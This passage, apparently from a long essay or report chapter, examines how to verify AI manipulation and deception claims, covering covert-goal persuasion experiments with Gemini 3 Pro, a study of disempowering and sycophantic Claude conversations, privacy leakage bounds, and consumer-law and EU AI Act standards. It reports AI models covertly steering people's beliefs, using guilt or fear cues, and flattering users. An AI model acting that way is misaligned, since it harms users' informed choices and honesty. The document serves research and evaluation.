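We can't judge an influence on someone's values only by the values he held before it. Someone who learns to love opera, or stops wanting to drink, may end up with values he would once have disliked, without having been manipulated. Judging only by his later values is worse, because it would excuse any influence thorough enough to make him glad of it, and the more completely a system changed his values, the more harmless it would look.

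We could instead ask what the man would think if he knew how the app chose its videos and what both kinds of evening were like. This informed self can object to the app even when the later self is content. But the earlier man and the later man might both learn everything about the app and still disagree because they value different things, and we would still have to decide whose judgment to use.

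Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people directly. A platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. This method relies on what users say they want, but it assumes that we can compare the judgements of a person's earlier and later selves, which some philosophers dispute. A platform that profits from people's time also has a reason to ignore the first answer.

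A verifier could add a rough test of the informed self by telling a random half of the users how the system works before asking for their approval. If the informed half of the video app's users approved much less than the others, that would be good evidence that approval depended on not knowing how the system works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a related experiment, which tests whether an interface that exposes AI manipulation can counter its effect on people's beliefs. The paper defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective.

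Which of these judgements we choose matters only if they disagree. In that case, the verifier can still report that users would have objected beforehand and approve now. This doesn't establish that users were harmed, but it is true whichever judgement we choose.

### An experiment with 10,101 people

Most experiments avoid the problem of changing values by measuring something simpler. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, one each on public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. They recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

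Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, this was how far they supported a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two fictitious supplements. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- One group talked to a model with a covert goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and instructions to use manipulative cues.
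- Another talked to a model with the same kind of covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive the participant or make up information.
- The control group didn't use AI. They turned over cards with short arguments that favoured one side.

The conversations lasted at least five turns each way. Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their bonus. The charities were fictitious, which the researchers explained at the end.

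The researchers looked for eight cues in the model's responses: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, creating doubt about the person's surroundings (such as the news media), creating doubt about her own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They measured this only in the policy experiments, where 30.3 per cent of responses contained at least one cue when the model was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when it had only a covert goal. By the definition behind these cues, a covert goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation.

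The next table gives the percentage of participants who changed their opinion in the direction the model or the cards were pushing. "Flipped" means they started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. "Strengthened" means they started on that side, or exactly in the middle, and moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the extreme.

| Change of opinion | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to use cues |
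|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, flipped | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy, strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Finance, flipped | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance, strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Health, flipped | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health, strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |

In the policy domain, instructing the model to manipulate more than tripled its rate of manipulative cues, but the two AI groups didn't differ significantly on any measure of belief or behaviour. Across all three domains, the instruction made a significant difference in three of twelve comparisons, two of them in health. How often a model uses manipulative cues is therefore not a good guide to whether it succeeds in manipulating people. These results don't show that the cues never work, because the instruction may also have changed how well the model argued.

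The individual cues also gave mixed results. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model maligned other groups or created doubt about their surroundings. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it was slightly persuasive.

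Results also varied by country. The researchers compared India with the UK and with the US on four measures in each domain, and 22 of the 24 comparisons showed a significant difference. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action in the policy and health experiments, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. These differences show that a result from one country may not hold in another. However, the comparisons combine all three groups, including people who only saw cards, so they don't show whether Indians are more or less vulnerable to AI in particular.

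### What the two measures leave out

The rate of cues measures the process of manipulation. It uses a fixed list of cues and definitions, and does not depend on how the person reacts. For example, a response that exaggerates a danger counts as an appeal to fear even if it doesn't frighten the reader. A developer can therefore test a model before release, but the result depends heavily on who judges whether a response contains a cue.

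Here a language model was the judge. It was right on 94.8 per cent of clear examples labelled by outside experts. The researchers then had two people label each response in a harder set, mostly borderline cases that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The judge matched those labels only 57.3 per cent of the time. Experts agreed with the judge more than with lay people, but only weakly. In simulated conversations, the judge flagged 22.3 per cent of responses when the model had a covert goal and 1.9 per cent when its instructions were just to help someone decide. So the large difference between the groups is probably real, but a judge using a slightly different definition of exaggerated danger could have given a figure quite far from 8.8 per cent.

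The other measure, efficacy, tracks outcomes regardless of how they came about. It keeps the direction of the push and the control group fixed. If one participant changes her mind because of a good argument about facial recognition, and another because the model made her feel guilty, both count equally. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call it *persuasive* efficacy. Since one conversation can contain both arguments and cues, nobody can tell from the before and after scores which of them worked. To separate the two, the researchers could add a group whose model openly argues for the same side using only facts and reasons.

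Measured efficacy also depends on how persuasive the cards are, because Akbulut and colleagues report it as an odds ratio, the odds of a change in an AI group divided by the odds in the control group. When the model was instructed to manipulate, a smaller share of people strengthened their beliefs in finance (49 per cent) than in health (59 per cent), but the odds ratio was much higher in finance (4.76) than in health (1.04). This is because the finance cards convinced few people, while the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, did about as well as the model. The researchers mention this as a possible explanation for the differences between domains.

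Neither measure shows whether anyone ended up worse off by their own standards. The researchers chose the direction of the push at random, so some participants presumably moved towards the fund or supplement that suited them better. Causing serious harm on purpose would have been unethical, so the researchers used a change of mind as a proxy for a bad outcome.

### Distortion in real conversations

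In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) look more directly at the person's own values. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, or her value judgements or actions less true to her own values.

The study's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might distort her view of reality by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort her value judgement by pressuring her to put economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. It might also distort her action by writing, at her request, a public comment that doesn't express her view. None of these distortions requires the system to have a hidden goal, so the study covers more than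 manipulation.

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are. If a woman asks for a message to end a relationship and says she will send it, we can't tell whether the message expresses what she wants. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measure the *potential* for distortion. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls what a patient knows about her illness and which medicines she can get. The doctor has the potential to disempower her, but whether that happens depends on what the doctor does and what the patient considers good for her.

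The researchers rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for reality distortion, which includes confirming a user's delusion, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer, though each occurred in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software (under 1 per cent). At a rate of 0.076 per cent, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

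They also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as users who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the model had written. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018 per cent, but none for value judgements. Value distortion could still have happened without being detected. Its usual sign is regret, and someone whose values have really changed may have nothing to regret, so the method can only find cases where the earlier values survive or come back.

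This study also used a language model as the rater. After a small model removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, Claude Opus 4.5 rated the roughly 110,000 that remained. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three kinds of potential and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Claude's rating matched the person's exactly 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time.

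The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale, someone who always answers "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". Fifty conversations are also too few to check the severe ratings, which are rare. About 1,140 conversations received a severe rating for reality distortion. If the model had wrongly given that rating to 1 in 200 of the conversations it saw, about half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. The first filter makes the opposite error. In a separate test, it removed about 12 per cent of the conversations that should have received a moderate or severe rating on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues say their figures aren't precise estimates. They have published their prompts, so other companies can repeat the study on their own data, but an outsider can't recheck these ratings without access to the private conversations.

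### Does approval mean consent?

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than the average.

Perhaps these users got what they wanted. Someone who asks for a script for a difficult conversation and receives a good one has good reason to be pleased. People often defer to doctors and lawyers without losing control of their lives, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Their measure of potential also flags people for delegating personal decisions, even if the result suits them. On this reading, an observer who overrules a user's thumbs up is replacing the user's values with the observer's own, which Sharma and colleagues warn AI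 systems against doing.

But the approval may also be part of the problem. The models most often risked distorting reality by flattering users and agreeing with what they already believed, which people tend to like. Users who showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief also gave more thumbs up than average. They could hardly object to a belief they didn't know was false. The video app's user approves of his new evenings for the same reason.

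Ratings were below average where there were signs that a value judgement or an action had actually been distorted. This is weak evidence that people withdraw their approval once they see what happened. Regret was one of the main signs the researchers used to find these cases, so we would expect low ratings whatever most users think. Also, only some users give ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer.

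We therefore can't tell from a thumbs up which reading is right, and each may be right about different users. The rating records what a user thinks after being influenced, usually within minutes. A better test would be to ask the same people again a month later, after showing a random half of them where the model had merely agreed with them or claimed to know something it couldn't. If the informed users still approved, it would be hard to deny that they had consented, but if their approval fell sharply, the original ratings would be poor evidence of consent.

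This matters for training because developers use human ratings to teach models which answers to give. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and is used to reward another model for giving them. The test used 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit answers that make people's decisions for them. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest didn't much change how often answers were disempowering. The preference model had also been trained to favor honest and harmless answers, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on thumbs up alone.

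## Guarantees that hold for every observer

To check most claims about manipulation, deception or impact, a verifier has to learn something about a particular person, such as what the nurse believed when she read the notice. A developer could remove this need by proving that no possible person can lose more than a stated amount. The bound would then cover the nurse whatever she believed, and the verifier would only have to check the proof.

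The method of arbitrary functions covers only people whose credences are smooth enough, and the permutation argument for POWER covers most, but not all, rearrangements of a goal. Research on privacy has produced bounds that cover every prior and a very wide range of goals. These bounds matter because how much a system reveals depends on the observer. Suppose the bus app tells advertisers whether each passenger works nights, and its report is right 80 per cent of the time. A colleague who already knows the nurse's shifts learns nothing from the report, but a stranger may learn a lot.

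### Measuring a leak

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures how much a system reveals. It describes the system as a channel, a table of the probability C(x, y) that the system produces output y when the secret is x. The app's channel is:

| | Report says "nights" | Report says "days" |
|---|---|---|
| She works nights | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| She works days | 0.2 | 0.8 |

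An observer has a prior π(x) over the secrets and a gain function g(w, x), which gives the value to her of taking action w when the secret is x. Before she sees a report, the most she can expect to gain is

V(before) = max over w of Σₓ π(x) g(w, x)

Once she can choose a different action for each report, she can expect

V(after) = Σ_y max over w of Σₓ π(x) C(x, y) g(w, x)

The leakage is V(after) / V(before). It depends on her beliefs through π and on her goals through g.

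For any prior and any gain function without negative values, the leakage is at most the sum of the largest numbers in each column of the channel. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014) call this the "Miracle Theorem" in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. To see why it holds, suppose every number in a report's column is replaced with the largest one. This can't lower the observer's expected gain, because no gain is negative. The most she can now expect from that report is the largest number times V(before), and adding up the reports gives the bound.

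For the app, the bound is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. An observer reaches it if she starts with a credence of 0.5 that the nurse works nights and gains 1 for a correct guess, because the report raises her chance of guessing correctly from 0.5 to 0.8, a factor of 1.6. Another observer is already 90 per cent sure that the nurse works days. If the report says "nights", his credence in days falls to 0.69, so he still guesses days. He is right with probability 0.9 with or without the report, so he gains nothing from it and the leakage is 1.

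But some observers with that prior can still exploit the report. Suppose an advertiser is also 90 per cent sure that the nurse works days. He earns £1 for showing a shopping offer to a day worker, £9 for showing a taxi offer to a night worker, and nothing for showing the wrong offer. The report raises the amount he can expect to earn from £0.90 to £1.44, a factor of 1.6. Alvim and colleagues prove that for any prior that gives every secret some probability, some gain function reaches the bound, as the advertiser's does here.

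They illustrate this with a cancer test that detects 90 per cent of cancers and wrongly flags 7 per cent of healthy people. If only 1 person in 125 has cancer, the best guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, so for someone who only wants to guess correctly the leakage is 1, which means the test reveals nothing useful. For someone who values finding a cancer 124 times as much as confirming good health, the leakage is 1.83, the most this channel allows. So a developer who reports no leakage has shown very little unless the result covers other goals too.

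### What the ratio leaves out

The bound fails if observers can lose money. Suppose someone with a credence of 0.51 that the nurse works days can bet £1 at even odds on whether the nurse does. He can expect to win £0.02 without the report and £0.60 with it, which is 30 times as much.

Alvim and colleagues therefore also bound the difference between the two expected gains. By their method, no observer can expect to gain more than 0.3 times their stakes from the app's report. An observer's stakes are the most that the payoff of any one action can vary with the secret. The gambler's stakes are £2, so the bound is £0.60, and he can expect to gain £0.58. This bound holds even when actions can lead to losses, but the verifier now has to know observers' stakes.

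A ratio can also be the same for very different leaks. In another of their examples, a program reveals the password of one randomly chosen user out of 1,000, and each password is one of 1,024 equally likely strings. This makes an attacker 1,024 times as likely to succeed, whether the goal is to guess all 1,000 passwords or any one of them. But an attacker who wants all of them still has practically no chance, while an attacker who wants any one is now certain to succeed.

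The bound also covers only what an observer can expect on average. *Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, describes an attacker who is 98 per cent sure that a password is A and gives B and C a credence of 0.01 each. She tries A, and the system rejects it. If the password is actually C, her credence in C has risen from 0.01 to 0.5, a fifty-fold increase, although the channel's bound is only 2. This is consistent with the bound because she gave a rejection a probability of only 0.02, so it adds little to the average she could expect. But the password's owner will care about the increase that actually happened.

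Clarkson and colleagues propose measuring how much closer the attacker's beliefs have come to the truth in the actual case. *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information*, by Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone, combines this approach with one based on guessing to handle attackers whose information is inaccurate or out of date. But a developer needs a bound on each possible output to protect everyone on every occasion.

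### Why nobody can promise that nothing will be learned

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they couldn't have learned without it. In *Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2006) proved that no useful database can meet this standard.

Her example involves the radio host Terry Gross. Suppose that Gross's exact height is sensitive, and that a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An observer knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. He can't work out her exact height from this alone, but he can with the database, even if Gross isn't in it.

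The general proof uses the database's answers as the key to a code. Suppose the bus operator truthfully publishes whether most of its passengers are women, and an observer has no idea what the answer will be. Someone who has seen all the data tells him that the nurse works nights if the answer is yes and days if it is no. He learns nothing about her shifts until the operator publishes the answer, and then he knows which she works. The same method works with any release from which people learn something they couldn't have predicted. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". They acknowledge that the observer in the proof is arguably contrived, but a guarantee for every observer has to cover him too.

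Encryption can meet a similar standard because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. A statistical database has no such protection, since its intended user may also be trying to learn someone's secret.

The proof rules out a guarantee of zero leakage, but leakage can still be limited. Alvim and colleagues show that the bound on a channel's leakage also covers indirect leaks, however the published data and the secret are connected. A truthful yes-or-no answer can at most double an observer's chance of guessing the secret correctly. It does so for the observer with the tip about the nurse, whose chance of guessing her shifts correctly rises from 0.5 to 1.

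### Taking part or staying out

Dwork's solution is to promise something else. The database may still reveal things about a person, but the results should be almost as likely if her data had been left out. A randomised procedure K gives ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(K(D₁) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(K(D₂) is in S)

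A smaller ε gives more privacy. The definition of differential privacy doesn't refer to anyone's beliefs or goals, so a verifier can examine a procedure and prove that it satisfies the definition.

Suppose the operator wants to publish how many of its passengers work nights, with ε = 0.5. Changing one record changes the count by at most 1, so the operator adds random noise to the count, with probability density at z proportional to exp(−|z|/2). If the true count changes from 400 to 401, the density of any published figure changes by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. The published figure is off by 2 on average, which hardly matters for planning buses.

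For an observer who knows every record except the nurse's, only two databases are possible. His odds that she works nights are his credence that she does, divided by one minus that credence. By Bayes' rule, the published figure can raise or lower these odds by a factor of at most 1.65.

| Credence before | Lowest possible afterwards | Highest possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.8% | 62.2% |
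| 10% | 6.3% | 15.5% |

These limits hold for every figure the operator might publish, however unlikely. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) calls someone with this much information a "strong adversary". An observer who knows less can learn more. Suppose he knows that the ten nurses on one ward all work the same shifts, but not which shifts. The possible databases now differ in ten records, so the published figure can multiply his odds by up to e^5, or about 148. This could raise his credence that the nurse works nights from 50 to 99.3 per cent.

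*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) explains why no useful release can limit such changes for every prior. For example, a study shows that smoking causes lung disease, and an insurer that didn't know this raises its premiums for smokers. Alice, who smokes, pays more whether or not she took part in the study.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith therefore compare an observer's actual credence after the release with the credence he would have if the procedure had produced the same output with a default value in place of the nurse's record. Their proof implies that for every prior, the odds he gives to any statement differ between the two cases by a factor of at most e^(2ε). With ε = 0.5, an observer whose credence would have been 50 per cent without her data can't end up above 73.1 per cent with it. The observer who knows about the ward may still become almost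 certain of her shifts, but he would have become almost certain without her record. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies this kind of comparison to the 2020 US census, also allows the attacker to believe in any connection between people's records.

The guarantee still depends on what counts as a record and on the baseline for comparison. If a record is a single trip and the nurse has made ten trips, the bound for all her data together is e^(10ε), not e^ε. The baseline is a database without the person's data, so Alice's higher premium doesn't count against the study, although she may mind the premium much more than the use of her data. There is a good reason to use this baseline, since a study that could never change what an insurer believes about smokers would be useless to doctors as well.

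Systems with the same ε can leak different amounts on average. Local differential privacy applies the definition to one person's data before it leaves her phone. The report about night work satisfies this with e^ε = 4, because whether she works nights changes the probability of each possible report by a factor of four. If the app sends a report for only one randomly chosen passenger in ten, e^ε is still 4, since the reports it does send are just as revealing. But the bound on average leakage falls from 1.6 to 0.9 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 1.06.

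In this case we can say which version is more private for every observer without calculating anyone's leakage. Anyone who receives all the reports could throw away nine in ten, so nobody can do better with the shorter list. Alvim and colleagues cite a proof that one channel is at least as private as another for every prior and every gain function only if it is equivalent to the other followed by some further processing. In *Beyond Epsilon*, Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) apply this test to seven methods of collecting data from people's devices. They find that some methods previously considered optimal leak more to every observer than a rival method does, while others can't be ranked because which one leaks more depends on the observer.

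### Why no bound covers every listener

None of these works applies the strategy to deception, and the following argument isn't taken from them. Suppose a developer promises that its system's notices will never move any possible listener away from the truth. The last bus is cancelled, and the system posts "The last bus is cancelled tonight". Before reading the notice, two passengers each have a credence of 0.5 that the bus is cancelled.

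The first passenger expects this notice with probability 0.9 if the bus is cancelled and 0.1 if it is running. After reading it, she has a credence of 0.9 that the bus is cancelled. The second passenger thinks the operator hides real cancellations to avoid complaints and invents others to prevent crowding, so she expects the notice with probability 0.1 if the bus is cancelled and 0.9 if it is running. After reading it, her credence that the bus is cancelled falls to 0.1. The notice is true, so it has misled her even though she applied Bayes' rule correctly.

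No system could keep the promise, however it worded the notice. Whatever the system posts, and even if it posts nothing, some possible listener would consider that choice more likely if the opposite were true.

Counting the possible listeners whom a message moves towards the truth doesn't distinguish an honest system from a lying one either, because both get the same score. For every listener whom a message moves towards the truth, there is another, with the two expectations swapped, whom it moves away. If the system lied and posted "The last bus is running", the second passenger would correctly conclude that it was probably cancelled.

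Privacy is different because the observers in those theorems can believe anything about the nurse but must all know the channel, which is the probability of each report if she works nights and if she works days. The designer sets those probabilities, and a verifier can read them from the code. The two passengers disagree about the channel because each has her own idea of when the operator posts such notices, and the system's code doesn't determine those ideas.

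Limiting the promise to listeners who know exactly how the system works is not enough, because they can be misled too. Clarkson and colleagues describe a program that reports a secret bit correctly 99 per cent of the time and otherwise reports the opposite. Someone who knows this and initially considers both values equally likely will be 99 per cent sure of the wrong value one time in a hundred.

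A developer could prevent this by requiring, as differential privacy does, that no notice be more than e^ε times as likely in one case as in the other. With ε = 0.5 and two equally reliable notices, each notice could be right at most 62.2 per cent of the time. Informed passengers would never be badly misled, but they would also learn little. That limit suits privacy, since we may want advertisers to learn very little about the nurse's shifts. But passengers read notices to find out whether their bus is coming, and an honest notice often has to move their beliefs a long way towards the truth.

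### Which claims can cover everyone

A limit on impact for every possible goal would be almost as empty as the promise about notices, because almost any action has the maximum impact on someone with some possible goal. For example, repainting the buses would be a total loss for someone whose only goal is to see a green bus tomorrow. A verifier therefore has to restrict the goals to say anything useful about the size of an impact.

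Some comparisons hold for everyone. If the operator adds a night bus and changes nothing else, no passenger who plans well becomes less able to reach her destination, wherever it is, because she can ignore the new bus. Her power therefore can't fall either, however we weight the possible destinations. If the operator adds one bus and cancels another, some possible passengers gain and others lose, so the verifier has to decide whose goals count.

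Manipulation has the same problem as deception, because almost any message could bypass the reasoning of someone with an unusual enough mind. But a verifier can still limit how closely the app targets people. Suppose the app shows the robbery report to 10 per cent of all passengers. With ε = 0.5, it could show the report to at most 16.5 per cent of those who have just lost their bus. A verifier could check this from the code and logs without knowing how anyone reacts. The report might still frighten the people who see it, but the app could do little to single out the passengers most likely to be frightened.

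For deception, the verifier has to restrict what listeners expect of the speaker, but can still allow almost any prior. The nurse and her colleague had different priors about whether their bus was running, but both thought the notice "Normal service tonight" was three times as likely to appear if it was running as if it wasn't. The notice therefore tripled the odds each of them gave to the bus running, and it would do the same for anyone with those expectations who wasn't already certain.

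If the bus was cancelled, a verifier can therefore say that the notice tripled the odds that every passenger in this class gave to a falsehood, without asking any of them what they believed beforehand. The verifier still needs evidence that real passengers have these expectations, and a reason to judge the notice by its effect on them rather than on a passenger who knows that the operator never counts last buses as normal service.

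## The reasonable person and agreement between judges

Before a verifier can say that a notice misleads passengers, someone has to decide whose reading of it counts. Courts and regulators have long faced the same choice, and they often replace the actual person with an imagined one, such as a reasonable consumer, so that everyone knows in advance which reader a business must consider.

### The reasonable consumer and the average consumer

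The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement (FTC, 1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead "the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances" about something likely to affect her choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the seller actually misled anyone, so it doesn't need to know what the nurse believed when she read the notice.

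Sellers aren't liable for every misunderstanding. In an example the FTC takes from a 1963 case, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but American bakers can still use the name. But a reading can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it. If reasonable consumers read a claim in two ways and one reading is false, the seller is liable for the false one, and fine print may not be enough to correct it.

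By this standard, "Normal service tonight" would probably be deceptive when the last bus isn't running. The notice is true for passengers who know that the operator doesn't count last buses. But other passengers can reasonably take it to mean that their bus is coming, and may wait for it. A definition of "normal service" on the operator's website wouldn't necessarily help.

When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how the claim would affect a reasonable member of that group. It would judge an advertisement offering a cure to terminally ill people by its effect on them, since they may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims. It would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. The standard replaces people's actual beliefs with those of a reasonable person, but it doesn't replace their goals. If consumers prefer one product to another,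 the FTC doesn't ask whether they have a good reason.

EU consumer law uses the standard of an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", and it takes social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. The EU's Court of Justice reconsidered this standard in 2024. Italy's competition authority had fined a bank, Compass Banca, €4.7 million for presenting borrowers with an insurance contract just as they signed for a loan. Borrowers could refuse the insurance, but the authority argued that this presentation made the two contracts look like a single offer. An Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer should share the biases that psychologists find in real people.

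As Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, the Court accepted that biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. But to declare a practice unfair, a national court needs proper evidence that the practice materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour in the particular situation, not just the possibility of a bias.

### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The main ban, in Article 5(1)(a), applies if all of these conditions hold:

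- Someone puts the system on the market or into service, or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
- The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

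The European Commission published guidelines on these terms in February 2025. They aren't binding, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. In the guidelines, "appreciably impairing" means substantially reducing someone's ability to make informed and autonomous decisions. To make an informed decision, a person must understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect the person's own behaviour. The distortion doesn't have to be intentional, so the ban can cover a system that learned from its training data to manipulate people. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

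Authorities normally have to consider the average individual in the group that the system targets, an approach the Commission borrows from consumer law. But if the manipulation is so personalised that they would learn little from an average, they may examine how the system affects specific individuals.

A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It also requires significant harm, but authorities don't have to show that the system appreciably impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision because, according to the Commission, these people's vulnerabilities already limit that ability.

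The bus app that showed the nurse a robbery report above the price of a taxi would probably not fall under either ban. One unnecessary taxi fare is hardly significant harm, although a fare every night could be for someone with very little money. Working nights also isn't a listed vulnerability. The guidelines even mention how much and where people travel as data that a company can use for targeting without exploiting a vulnerable group. So complying with Article 5 doesn't show that a system doesn't manipulate people. General consumer law may still apply to the app. That law doesn't require significant harm, and the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

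The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed in November, would repeal the directive that now contains the average-consumer test. According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would re-enact the directive's substance as a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty fairly specific obligations. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal. Specific obligations would help verifiers, who can often check whether an interface follows a precise rule without deciding how an average consumer would react to the interface.

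### What people think and what they should think

A verifier could find out how a typical passenger reads a notice by asking a sample of passengers. This gives a statistical standard, based on what people actually think. A normative standard is based on what they should think, which a judge has to decide.

In *Healthcare at Home Limited v The Common Services Agency* (2014), the UK Supreme Court rejected a statistical reading of one such standard. Healthcare at Home had lost a contract to provide medical services in Scotland. It complained that the invitation to tender was unclear, and called witnesses who had understood the criteria differently from the winning company. The law required criteria that all reasonably well-informed and normally diligent bidders would interpret in the same way. Healthcare at Home argued that its witnesses were such bidders, so their evidence showed how bidders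 of this kind understood the criteria.

Lord Reed, with whom the other four judges agreed, compared this imagined bidder to the reasonable man of English law, traditionally a passenger on the Clapham omnibus. It would be a mistake to call actual passengers to testify about what they would have done, because the reasonable man is a standard that the court applies. Even if the witnesses were proven to be reasonable men, their evidence would be "beside the point". The court can hear evidence about the circumstances, but, in an older phrase that Lord Reed quotes, the reasonable man's spokesman "is and must be the court itself". His practical reasons for an objective standard are that it treats bidders equally, makes the law more predictable and allows quicker decisions.

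The European Commission's guidelines likewise say that the average-consumer test isn't statistical, so nobody has to prove that a practice would distort the decisions of a certain percentage of consumers. But the Commission advises courts and authorities to use evidence about how people behave.

The FTC relies more on what consumers actually think. If an advertisement's meaning isn't clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC requires other evidence, such as surveys, expert opinion or consumers' testimony. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft products sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The FTC also counts a practice as deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, but doesn't specify a percentage.

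Suppose a survey finds that 30 per cent of passengers who read "Normal service tonight" wrongly expect the last bus to run. The operator would pass a statistical standard that allows a notice to mislead up to half of its readers, and fail one that allows only 10 per cent. Another verifier can check either verdict by repeating the survey. A normative standard also requires judging whether those passengers were entitled to expect the bus. If the operator had printed its definition of normal service on every ticket for twenty years, one judge might say they weren't. Another might say they were, because nobody reads the back of a ticket. A larger survey could measure how many people read their tickets, but it couldn't settle whether passengers should be expected to read them.

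A statistical standard is easier to check, but it can reward an operator for a bad record. If the operator's notices have been wrong so often that passengers ignore them, a new false notice will mislead almost nobody. The operator would then pass a survey of passengers, though a judge could still say that passengers should be able to rely on its notices.

### Whose reason?

Critics of the reasonable person standard often say it hides whose point of view a judge is using. A judge who has never had to walk home from a night shift may think the nurse's fear is unreasonable and mistake this view for a neutral one. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a US federal appeals court assessed a sexual harassment claim from the perspective of a reasonable woman because it thought a supposedly sex-blind standard tended to favour men's views.

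Hinrichs and De Hert describe similar criticism of the average consumer standard. It is becoming less realistic because companies can now use data to find and exploit each customer's biases. Some scholars would therefore treat vulnerability as something everyone can experience instead of a special status for a few groups. The Court of Justice didn't take up this idea in the Compass Banca case. Hinrichs and De Hert also expect national courts to disagree about when a bias has distorted someone's behaviour, since the Court left them so much discretion. If they are right, the standard will vary between countries.

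One reply is to name the group. The FTC names children, the elderly and the terminally ill as examples, and Article 5(1)(b) specifies kinds of vulnerability. Naming the group lets other people see and challenge part of the judge's discretion, though it doesn't remove it. The operator can object that "night workers without a car" is the wrong group for a notice that the whole city reads, and the nurse can reply that the last bus mainly carries night workers.

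But any fixed list leaves people out. The European Commission excludes loneliness from Article 5(1)(b) because anyone can be lonely, though a system that exploits it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). And if we keep adding details to the description of a group, we eventually reach a group with one member, such as Sen's frightened man who mistakes an umbrella for a gun.

An app that writes a different message for each passenger raises this problem in practice, because each message has a target group of one. The Commission's solution is to look at specific individuals, but then the verifier again needs evidence about what the nurse believed and felt. It may be better to judge the rule the app uses to choose its messages. The verifier could run the app on a random sample of passengers, let it personalise as usual, and count how many form a false belief about their bus.

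### Why a group might need shared odds

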